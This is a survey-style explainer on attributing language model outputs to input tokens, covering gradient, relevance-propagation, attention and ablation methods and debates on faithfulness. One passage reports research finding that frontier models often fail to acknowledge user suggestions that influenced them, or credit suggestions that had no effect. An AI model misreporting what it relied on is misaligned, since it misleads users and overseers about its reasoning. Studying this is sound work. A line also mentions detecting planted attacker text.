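# Attributing language model outputs to input tokens: methods, unsupervised detection of salient tokens, and reliability

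## What does it mean to attribute generated text to its input?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, which represents how much that part contributed to the output. A language model writes text by predicting it piece by piece, and the scores are assigned to the words it read, such as those in a report it summarised or an English sentence it translated into French. People use the scores to look for the evidence behind an answer, the source of an error or the passage a claim came from. Computing them requires no labelled examples, so anyone with enough access to the model can do it for any text. A high score does not by itself prove that the model relied on a word, and researchers still disagree about how to check.

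### How a language model writes

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Most common words are single tokens, and rarer ones break into pieces. In a sample vocabulary from Columbia University's *COMS 4705*, a course on language processing, "undoubtedly" is one token, while the misspelling "beeaaaach" splits into several. The model replaces each token with an embedding, which LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* defines as the token's vector. A vector is a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings have vectors that lie close together. The rest of the model's computation is arithmetic on these vectors.

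After that arithmetic, the model has one vector for the last position in the text. It converts this vector into a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The textbook chapter *Transformers* explains that models commonly reuse the embedding table in reverse for this step. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

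The model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. This is autoregressive generation. If x is the prompt and y an answer of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the generated prefix, the tokens the model has already generated and now takes as input. Products of many small probabilities are awkward to work with, so researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use this sum, the sequence log-probability, as the quantity to explain.

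Researchers first designed many attribution methods for classifiers, which take an input and return one label. A language model instead generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for every later step. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." When the model predicts "noir", the prefix "Le chien est" helps determine what kind of word comes next, while "black" supplies the meaning. Scores spread over the whole context concentrate on the French prefix, and scores restricted to the prompt concentrate on "black". Both results can be correct, so whoever computes the scores has to decide beforehand whether to attribute the token to the whole context or only to the prompt.

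### From probabilities to scores

Every attribution needs a target, the single number to explain. It may be the log-probability of one generated token or of a whole answer. Take this context: "Ana lives in Porto. Ben lives in Oslo. Both teach chemistry." The question is "Where does Ben live?" and the model answers "Oslo". Assume that every word and every full stop is one token, and let the target be the natural logarithm of the probability of "Oslo". The scores for the context might look like this (the numbers are invented):

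| Sentence | Attribution score of each token |
|---|---|
| First | Ana 0.0; lives 0.0; in 0.0; Porto −0.2; full stop 0.0 |
| Second | Ben 1.2; lives 0.1; in 0.2; Oslo 3.0; full stop 0.0 |
| Third | Both 0.0; teach 0.0; chemistry 0.0; full stop 0.0 |

Suppose the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.80 given the full context. Removing the word "Oslo" from the second sentence lowers the probability to 0.04. The logarithm of the probability falls by 3.0, which is the score for that word. Removing "Porto" eliminates a rival answer and raises the probability to 0.95, so the score for "Porto" is negative.

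Ablation means removing, masking or replacing part of the input and measuring how the target changes. It also provides a common working definition of influence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a set of tokens as influential if removing them would substantially affect what the model generates. Other methods avoid ablation's repeated model runs by computing scores from the model's gradients (how fast the target changes as the embeddings change) or attention weights (how strongly the model draws on each earlier token).

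A token is salient if its score passes a chosen threshold or ranks near the top. With a threshold of 1.0, the salient tokens in the example are "Ben" and "Oslo", probably the two words a person would underline. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 adds "lives" and "in".

The target can also come from a model that grades text instead of writing it. A reference-free metric scores generated text automatically, without a human-written correct answer. In translation, it takes the source sentence and the machine's translation and returns a quality score. If that score is the target, the words that lowered it are possible translation errors.

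### Training data and written citations

Attribution to the input covers only the text the model processes while it answers. Training data attribution covers the documents that shaped the model's weights. For example, *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) ranks training samples by comparing their loss under two copies of the model adjusted in opposite directions. A citation that a model writes in its answer differs from both, because it is itself generated text and can name a source that had no effect on the answer.

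Two terms distinguish citation from influence. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls an attribution corroborative if the source supports the statement. This does not depend on the model, because the same sources would support the same sentence if another model had produced it. The paper uses "contributive" only for training sources. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) apply the term to the prompt, where a contributive source is one that caused the model to write the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a search for supporting sources may find nothing, while a contributive method should find the misread sentence.

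Current models answer badly when asked what they relied on, although asking them would be simpler. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models questions together with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming whatever they had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in four further runs without it. Nine of the eleven models acknowledged influential suggestions in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so in 71% and 55%, but they also credited the user in 65% and 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

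Fine-tuning can partly correct this failing. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on their own responses, changing only the final line to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90, where random guessing scores 0.50.

An older model did no better when it had to choose among documents. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B had to name the document whose removal would change its decision most, and it was right on 26% of 200 questions. Longer explanations have a similar problem. Admoni and colleagues computed attribution scores for two small Llama models, once for the answer and once for the explanation the model gave afterwards, and compared how the two sets of scores ranked the input tokens. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, average agreement was 0.11 to 0.22 with an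 ablation method and 0.39 to 0.46 with a gradient method. The explanations drew on different input words than the answers, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the attribution method.

### What "unsupervised" means here

A supervised method learns from examples that people have labelled. Jurafsky and Martin call the first stage of training a language model self-supervised, because the next word in the text is the correct answer. Attribution scores are unsupervised in a related sense, because they come from the model's own probabilities and internal numbers, and nobody marks which words are important. Developers do train most chat models further on human-written answers and human preferences, but those labels concern what a good answer looks like. Even the attention method of Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, which learns how much weight to give each part of the model, learns from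 ablations rather than human labels.

This matters because human annotation of evidence is scarce. For *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) wanted translations in which people had marked both the words that depend on earlier sentences and the cues that determine those words. They knew of one such corpus. After filtering it and annotating part of a second one themselves, they had 650 examples.

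PECoRe, the method of Sarti and colleagues, can run without human annotations. It compares the probability of each generated word with and without the preceding context and selects the words whose probability changes markedly, which are called context-sensitive tokens. For example, a model translating into French might write "elles" (feminine "they") with the context and "ils" (masculine "they") without it. PECoRe then scores the words in the context to find which ones led to the choice. Sarti and colleagues tested PECoRe against human annotations, then applied it to translations that nobody had annotated.

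Much of the interest in attribution comes from the prospect of finding evidence, errors and sources in text without paying people to mark them first. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues used attribution to check generated statements against the passages that led to them, reasoning that a statement is less likely to be accurate if those passages do not support it. They also used it to cut irrelevant material from long prompts and to look for text that an attacker had planted to control the answer.

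### Faithful and plausible

An attribution method gives every token a score, even if the score means nothing. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested attention and gradient scores on seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the top-scored fifth of the tokens, deleted the rest and measured how much of the model's original prediction survived, then did the same with random sets of equal size. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method, the random tokens preserved the prediction better more often than the top-scored ones did. Gradient scores accounted for most of these cases. In some film reviews, they ranked "a" above adjectives such as "gorgeous".

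A reader would spot that failure at once, but failures are harder to detect when the scores look right. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Researchers usually measure the plausibility of attribution scores by their agreement with the words that human annotators mark. The scores in the Oslo example are plausible, but we would have to know how the model produced its output to tell whether they are faithful.

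Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Tests also should not depend on the correct answers to the task, since a method should explain mistakes as well as successes. Even evidence that explanations help users does not show that they are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model reached its output.

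A passage can also support an answer and still receive a low attribution score. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a passage of documentation which correctly states that the command df.append() works in version 1.x of pandas, a Python library for handling data. A person would mark the passage as the evidence for the answer. But if the model learned the fact in training, it can answer without the passage, and the passage may score close to zero. Trinh and colleagues also compared rankings of passages from a base model and from a copy with further training. For Llama 3 8B, the two models' rankings overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43 across four attribution methods, where 1 means identical order.

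Trinh and colleagues count such low scores as unfaithful because the passage still contains the knowledge that the answer relies on. By the removal standard, the low score is accurate because removing the passage does not change the answer. Which judgment is right depends on whether a score should measure the effect of the text or of the knowledge in it.

Agreement with human marks is therefore a poor measure of faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty compared the two on a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They measured faithfulness by success against random tokens, and its correlation with overlap with human-marked words was below 0.04 in absolute value for each of three models. About 400 examples per model were enough to detect a strong correlation, but could have missed a weak one.

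Faithfulness cannot be measured directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls validating it an open problem, since every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that three established tests can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful.

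Tests of the same explanation can conflict. Suppose the context states twice that Ben lives in Oslo, and an explanation marks only the first statement. If a tester keeps only the marked words, the model's answer stays the same, which counts in the explanation's favour. But the answer also stays the same if the tester deletes those words, which counts against the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" leaves choices open, and that evaluators should justify those choices by the use they have in mind. Jacovi and Goldberg had already rejected strict faithfulness as a goal in 2020. They argued that an explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong on some inputs, and that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

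## How do gradients, attention and relevance propagation score tokens?

Most methods based on gradients, relevance propagation or attention need one forward pass through the model and at most one backward pass. They also need access to the model's internal values. Because they define "contribution" differently, two correctly implemented methods can rank the same tokens differently.

### Gradients

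The gradient of the target with respect to a token's embedding is a vector with one rate of change for each embedding dimension. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradients for all input tokens in a single backward pass. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) timed this on one short translation prompt. The forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

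The simplest score is the length of that vector, the gradient norm. If $F$ is the target and $e_t$ the embedding of token $t$, the score is

$$s_t = \lVert \nabla_{e_t} F \rVert_2$$

The gradient norm measures the largest effect that a tiny change to the embedding could have on the target. Because the norm is never negative, it cannot distinguish a word that supports the answer from one that competes with it, as "Oslo" and "Porto" did in the earlier example.

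Gradient times input keeps the sign. It multiplies each dimension of the embedding by its gradient and adds up the products:

$$s_t = \sum_i e_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{t,i}}$$

The idea of scoring tokens with gradients comes from linear models, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature adds to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the gradient as the deep network's counterpart to the coefficient.

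Deep networks are not linear, so gradient times input can count the same effect twice. This happens even with a product of two numbers, and transformers contain many such products. For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the gradient with respect to each input is the value of the other, which is 1, so gradient times input gives each a score of 1. The scores sum to 2, but $f$ rises only from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each score is correct by itself, because setting either input to zero lowers $f$ by 1, but adding them counts that same unit twice.

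Gradients also vanish where a function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays level. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for the rise. Something similar happens when a language model assigns a token a probability close to 1. The derivative of the token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is one minus its probability, so at a probability of 0.999 the gradient is almost zero. Using the logit as the target avoids this particular problem.

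### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with flat regions. The user picks a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line from it to the real input $x$, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the distance moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For $f = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ at each point is $\alpha$, which averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance from the baseline, which is 1, gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5. By symmetry, $x_2$ also scores 0.5. The scores sum to 1, which is the change in $f$.

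This is completeness, and it holds in general:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives the total change. The theorem needs a function without jumps, and mixture-of-experts models can violate this condition because they switch between subnetworks.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points:

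$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With 20 points, the product example gives 0.525 for each input and a total of 1.05. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral. By completeness, the scores should add up to the change in the target, so if they don't, the sum needs more points. Scores can pass this check without being faithful, because it only tests whether the arithmetic is accurate.

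Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For $x_1 x_2$, a path that first raises $x_1$ from 0 to 1 and then does the same for $x_2$ gives scores of 0 and 1, because the product changes only while $x_2$ rises. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values, but they acknowledge that some choices are still subjective. For example, for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. Averaging over the two orders of changing the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values gives each input half the credit.

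The baseline matters just as much, because the scores explain only the change in output from the baseline. If the baseline in the product example is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output still changes by 1, but $x_1$ stays fixed and scores 0, while $x_2$ scores 1. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the model's output is close to zero, and suggest the all-zero embedding for text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list alternatives such as the average input or many samples from the training data.

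All-zero embeddings are unlike any text in a language model's training data, and Liu and colleagues showed that using them as the baseline can distort Integrated Gradients scores. In one of their prompts, Llama-3.2 1B predicted that a person was a "liberal", and the gradient norm was highest at the word "Columbia". Integrated Gradients gave far more of the score to the first few tokens and obscured "Columbia". Along the path, the gradients near the baseline were large and concentrated on the earliest positions, falling off roughly exponentially after that. These gradients dominated the sum, although their inputs were close to all-zero embeddings.

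### From dimensions to tokens

Integrated Gradients produces one score per embedding dimension, so each token in Llama 3.1 8B gets 4,096 scores. Adding up a token's scores keeps the sign and preserves completeness, because the token scores then have the same total as the dimension scores. Taking the length of the vector of scores instead loses both properties.

Summing a token's scores across dimensions can reverse the ranking given by the vector's length. If a token has two dimensions with scores of 3.0 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1, which makes the token look irrelevant, but the length is about 4.2. Liu and colleagues used lengths for gradient times input and for Integrated Gradients, so part of the score on the early tokens may come from positive and negative values that would have cancelled in a sum. Results published under the same method name are therefore not always comparable. A similar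 choice arises when a word is split into several tokens, because adding their scores preserves the total and averaging them does not.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the value of the target at the output and divides it among the neurons one layer down, then repeats this until it reaches the input. The amount being divided is the relevance. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) states the governing principle, which is that total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. If neuron $j$ adds up inputs $a_i$ with weights $w_{ij}$ to get $z_j$, a common rule is

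$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by something close to zero. A neuron with a value of 3, to which two inputs contributed 2 and 1, and with a relevance of 6 passes back 4 and 2. At an activation function, which bends a single number, the relevance passes through unchanged, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains. The same paper notes that early versions for transformers applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately.

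Attention is harder, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for this. It splits the relevance of a product evenly between its two factors, so $x_1 x_2$ yields 0.5 and 0.5, as with Integrated Gradients but without a path to integrate over. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes the efficient form as

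$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x F$$

where $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension and the tilde marks a gradient computed with altered rules at certain layers. In other words, this is gradient times input with a modified backward pass, at about the same cost. On simple ReLU networks without bias terms, Sarpong and Commey note, basic LRP and gradient times input coincide.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input, because its rules depend on how each network computes its output. Gradients are the same for both networks. The difference in LRP scores is a flaw if the explanation is meant to show how the output responds to the input. But Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that reflects the process behind an output, and by that definition, different explanations may be appropriate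 for two networks that compute the same output differently.

### Attention weights

Attention is the step in which a transformer moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. In each head, position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and every position $j$ up to and including $i$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The head compares the query with the keys, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and mixes the value vectors in those proportions:

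$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{n \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Raw attention uses $\alpha_{ij}$ as the score of token $j$, with $i$ as the position that predicts the next token. The forward pass already computes these weights, but Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every generated token has 1,024 sets of weights, and the user has to pick some or average them. Above the first layer, the vector at position $j$ also already contains information from other tokens.

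Attention rollout tries to trace that mixing back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer into a matrix $A^{(l)}$, usually adds a term for the part of each vector that skips the attention step, and multiplies the matrices:

$$\tilde{A} = A^{(L)} A^{(L-1)} \cdots A^{(1)}$$

If position 3 gives position 2 a weight of 0.5 in the upper layer, and position 2 gives position 1 a weight of 0.4 in the lower layer, that route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the influence of token 1 on position 3. Rollout adds up all such routes. In a deep model, this spreads the score thinly over many tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well several methods ranked the answer words within a passage for 350 questions. Rollout scored 0.147 on a scale where 1 is perfect, only slightly better than the 0.113 for random scores.

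Raw attention and rollout also suffer from attention sinks. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, and in most language models the weight then goes mainly to the first token, often a marker that means only "start of text". Scores based on attention therefore rank that token at or near the top. The remedy is to multiply each weight by the token's value. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the first token, whose value is −0.1, and 0.2 to "Oslo", whose value is 3 (single numbers here, for simplicity). The first token adds −0.08 to the output and "Oslo" adds 0.60.

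Multiplying the weight by the length of the value vector gives scores of 0.08 and 0.60, which already puts "Oslo" on top. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, also take account of direction. If $v_j$ now stands for the value vector after the layer's output projection and $o_i$ for the layer's combined output, their score is

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

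The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The scores sum to 1, and in the example they are −0.15 and 1.15. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution. For later tokens, they explained 45%, and weight and direction together explained 83%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the tokens that each method ranked highest in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Predictions got worse by the most when they removed the tokens ranked highest by contribution weights. They compared contribution weights only with other attention-based scores, and left sink tokens out of the main test.

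However, shrinking the first token's value vector towards zero steadily worsened the model's predictions. This vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, and Cunningham and Muça Cirone think it cancels the noise that many small attention weights would otherwise add. So a token that carries no information about the answer can still be influential by the removal standard.

Contribution weights explain a layer's output, but not why the model chose a particular token. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, use a gradient to make the scores specific to the target token. Their method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies each weighted value vector by the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention output, sums over the dimensions and sets negative results to zero. It therefore finds input tokens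 that favour the target token, but not those that oppose it.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers began using attention weights to interpret document classifiers in 2016 and translation models soon after, according to Lan and colleagues. Jain and Wallace challenged this practice in *Attention Is Not Explanation* (2019). They studied classifiers built from recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word. The attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. Jain and Wallace could also find very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged, which suggests that the original weights were not the reason for the prediction.

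Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with *Attention Is Not Not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace had searched for the alternative weights separately for each input, without retraining, so no actual model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention, which proved harder. When they used both sets of weights in a simpler model, the original weights were more useful. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not refute the first.

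Part of the quarrel is over whether an explanation has to be the only one. The experiments, in any case, concerned networks with a single layer of attention. For current transformers, there is more direct evidence from Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They replaced the top-ranked tokens with zeros, which should lower the probability of the correct next token, and then replaced all the others, which should preserve it. The total is the second probability minus the first, summarised over different numbers of tokens. These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

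| Method | Factual completion | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Raw attention, average | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
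| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Averaged raw attention beat every gradient method on all three datasets, while rollout, which is meant to improve on it, did much worse. The success of raw attention is evidence against the view that attention weights are uninformative. But the weights do not explain how the model works, because they leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. AT2, the attention method of Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, learns from ablations which heads to rely on.

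### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The method in the last row of the table is a relative of LRP. Layer-wise target propagation starts from the vector whose product with the model's final vector gives the target token's logit. It carries this vector back through the layers, holding the attention weights and other switches at the values they had in the forward pass, and sends part of it through the queries and keys that produced those weights. Each token's score is the product of its embedding with the vector that arrives at its position:

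$$s_i = e_i \cdot t_i^{(0)}$$

The method of Jantsch and colleagues needs only one forward and one backward pass. Its treatment of the softmax breaks completeness, which they accept in exchange for more stable results. The method had the best total on every dataset, but on two of the three, raw attention was slightly better at finding tokens whose removal hurts the prediction. The results table omits AttnLRP, the closest competitor, so it is unclear how much the new rules add.

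MACS, the method of Lan and colleagues, uses only attention. For each layer $l$, it takes the strongest attention that any head pays to input token $i$, $m_{l,i}$, after sharing out the attention to the generated prefix equally among the input tokens. It then multiplies across layers:

$$C_i = \prod_l \left(0.8\,m_{l,i} + 0.2\right)$$

A token must receive strong attention in most layers to score well, and the 0.2 keeps any single layer from erasing its score. In the test where rollout scored 0.147, MACS scored 0.601 and AttnLRP 0.565, each with a margin of error of 0.03. When Lan and colleagues removed tokens instead, AttnLRP did slightly better. The first test measures agreement with the known answer location, so it concerns plausibility. It also counts only each method's best generation step, which nobody could identify without knowing the answer.

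Jacobian Scopes, from Liu and colleagues, change what the gradient norm explains. Let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's final vector $y$ with respect to the embedding of token $t$. The score is

$$s_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

and the choice of $v$ sets the question. With the target token's output vector as $v$, this is the gradient norm of its logit. The Fisher Scope instead uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole probability distribution most. This suits translation, where several next words may be equally good and explaining one of them would be arbitrary. The Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself, because the length of $y$ controls how sharply the probabilities peak.

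Liu and colleagues tested attribution methods on six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets by zeroing the top-ranked tokens. The best of three Scopes significantly beat the better of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in 10 of 12 settings. The margins were often small, such as 1.32 against 1.28 for Llama-3.2 1B on one dataset, and choosing the best Scope after seeing the results slightly favours the Scopes. More surprisingly, the Fisher and Temperature Scopes did well even though they were not given the token they would be tested on. Integrated Gradients did much worse than gradient times input on Llama-3.2 3B, but clearly better on a larger Llama model in tests by Jantsch and colleagues. So rankings from one model and set of tasks don't reliably carry over to others.

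HETA goes beyond first derivatives. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, combine three quantities:

$$s_i = M_i\,(0.5\,S_i + 0.5\,I_i)$$

$M_i$ is a form of attention rollout weighted by value vectors. $S_i$ uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, to measure curvature, or how fast the gradient changes. $I_i$ measures how much masking the token shifts the model's output probabilities. None of these can be negative, so HETA also can't distinguish tokens that support the output from tokens that oppose it.

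The product example shows why curvature could help. At (0, 0) both gradients of $x_1 x_2$ are zero, and the entire rise to 1 comes from the second derivative that involves both inputs. But the estimator that Pramanik and colleagues give for $S_i$ changes one token slightly and measures how the gradient at that same token changes. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ belonged to different tokens, it would return zero. Second derivatives are also zero in their own example of a failure, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at (0, 0) with baseline (−1, −1), because the function is flat around (0, 0). Gradients and Integrated Gradients both give zero there even though the function rises further out. The function is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so Integrated Gradients has no difference to attribute.

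HETA's reported results are very strong. On one dataset with the model GPT-J, it scored 10.3 on a masking test called Soft-NC, while the best of nine other methods scored 2.05. Huang and Chan found that this test is flawed because it uses the attribution scores as masking probabilities, so a method can do better simply because its scores are larger on average and it masks more text. Pramanik and colleagues also used a test that subtracts the share of the attribution score on an irrelevant passage from the share on the evidence, as marked by two GPT models. A difference between two shares cannot exceed 1, yet HETA's results range from 4.25 to 5.10, and four of the other methods also exceed 1. These results cannot match the test's definition, so HETA's lead needs to be measured again before anyone relies on it. HETA also takes more time and memory than the other methods, and for the 70-billion-parameter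 Llama model, Pramanik and colleagues computed the second-order terms in only the last six layers.

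## How does removing or replacing input score tokens?

Ablation methods score the input by running the model again on altered versions of it. Most need no gradients or attention weights, so some also work on models that a company offers only through an API. Their main drawback is the number of model calls, which ranges from a few dozen to more than a million for one answer. The scores also depend on what each method puts in place of the removed text.

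### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out, or occlusion, removes one unit of the input at a time. A unit can be a token, a phrase or a whole sentence. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without unit $i$, the score is

$$s_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Removing or replacing each unit in turn takes one model call for the original input and one for each unit. If the target is the probability of an answer the model has already given, each call is a single forward pass, because the model only has to score the existing answer. A context of 98 sentences takes 99 passes, and the same context split into 2,000 tokens takes 2,001.

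Each score measures the effect of a single removal, not the combined effect of several. Suppose the context contains both "Ben lives in Oslo" and "Ben's flat is in Oslo". The target is the probability of the answer "Oslo", which is 0.8 with one or both sentences and 0 with neither. Removing either sentence alone leaves the probability at 0.8, so each sentence scores 0. Both scores are correct, but the model did not ignore the sentences, because removing both lowers the probability to 0.

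### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. For text, let $v(S)$ be the target when the input keeps only the units in the set $S$. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the general formula, which for a set $D$ of $N$ units can be written as

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{N-1}{k}^{-1}\sum_{\substack{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}\\ |S|=k}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

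The term in brackets is what unit $i$ adds to a set that lacks it. The formula averages this term over all sets of each size, then over the sizes. Adding the units one at a time in every possible order and averaging what $i$ contributes when it is added gives the same result.

The two Oslo sentences can be added to the context in two orders. The first sentence raises the probability by 0.8 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. The second sentence also gets 0.4. Shapley values satisfy completeness, so the two scores sum to 0.8, the whole change in probability between the empty and the full context. Each score is a sentence's share of that change, and no removal in this example changes the probability by 0.4.

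Now suppose the sentences are "Ben lives with Ana" and "Ana lives in Oslo", and the model needs both to answer. The probability is 0.8 with both and 0 otherwise. Removing either one now costs the full 0.8, while the Shapley values stay the same:

| Situation | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Either sentence is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| The answer requires both | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 |

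In the second case, the leave-one-out scores add up to 1.6 because they count the same effect twice, as gradient times input did for a product. The Shapley values add up correctly in both cases but do not distinguish a redundant sentence from a necessary one. Leave-one-out is better for checking whether a single sentence can safely be cut, and Shapley values are better for finding all the text that supports an answer.

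The exact calculation requires computing the target for every subset of the units, which means about a million subsets for 20 sentences and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98. Practical methods therefore sample some of the subsets or restrict which units they remove together.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, estimates the scores by regression. It removes random sets of units, records the target each time and fits a linear model to the results. Let $z^{(j)}$ be a list with a 1 for each unit that ablation $j$ keeps and a 0 for each unit it removes, and let $x^{(j)}$ be the resulting input. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, write the fit as

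$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi\big(z^{(j)}\big)\Big(w^\top z^{(j)} - F\big(x^{(j)}\big)\Big)^2 + \lambda R(w)$$

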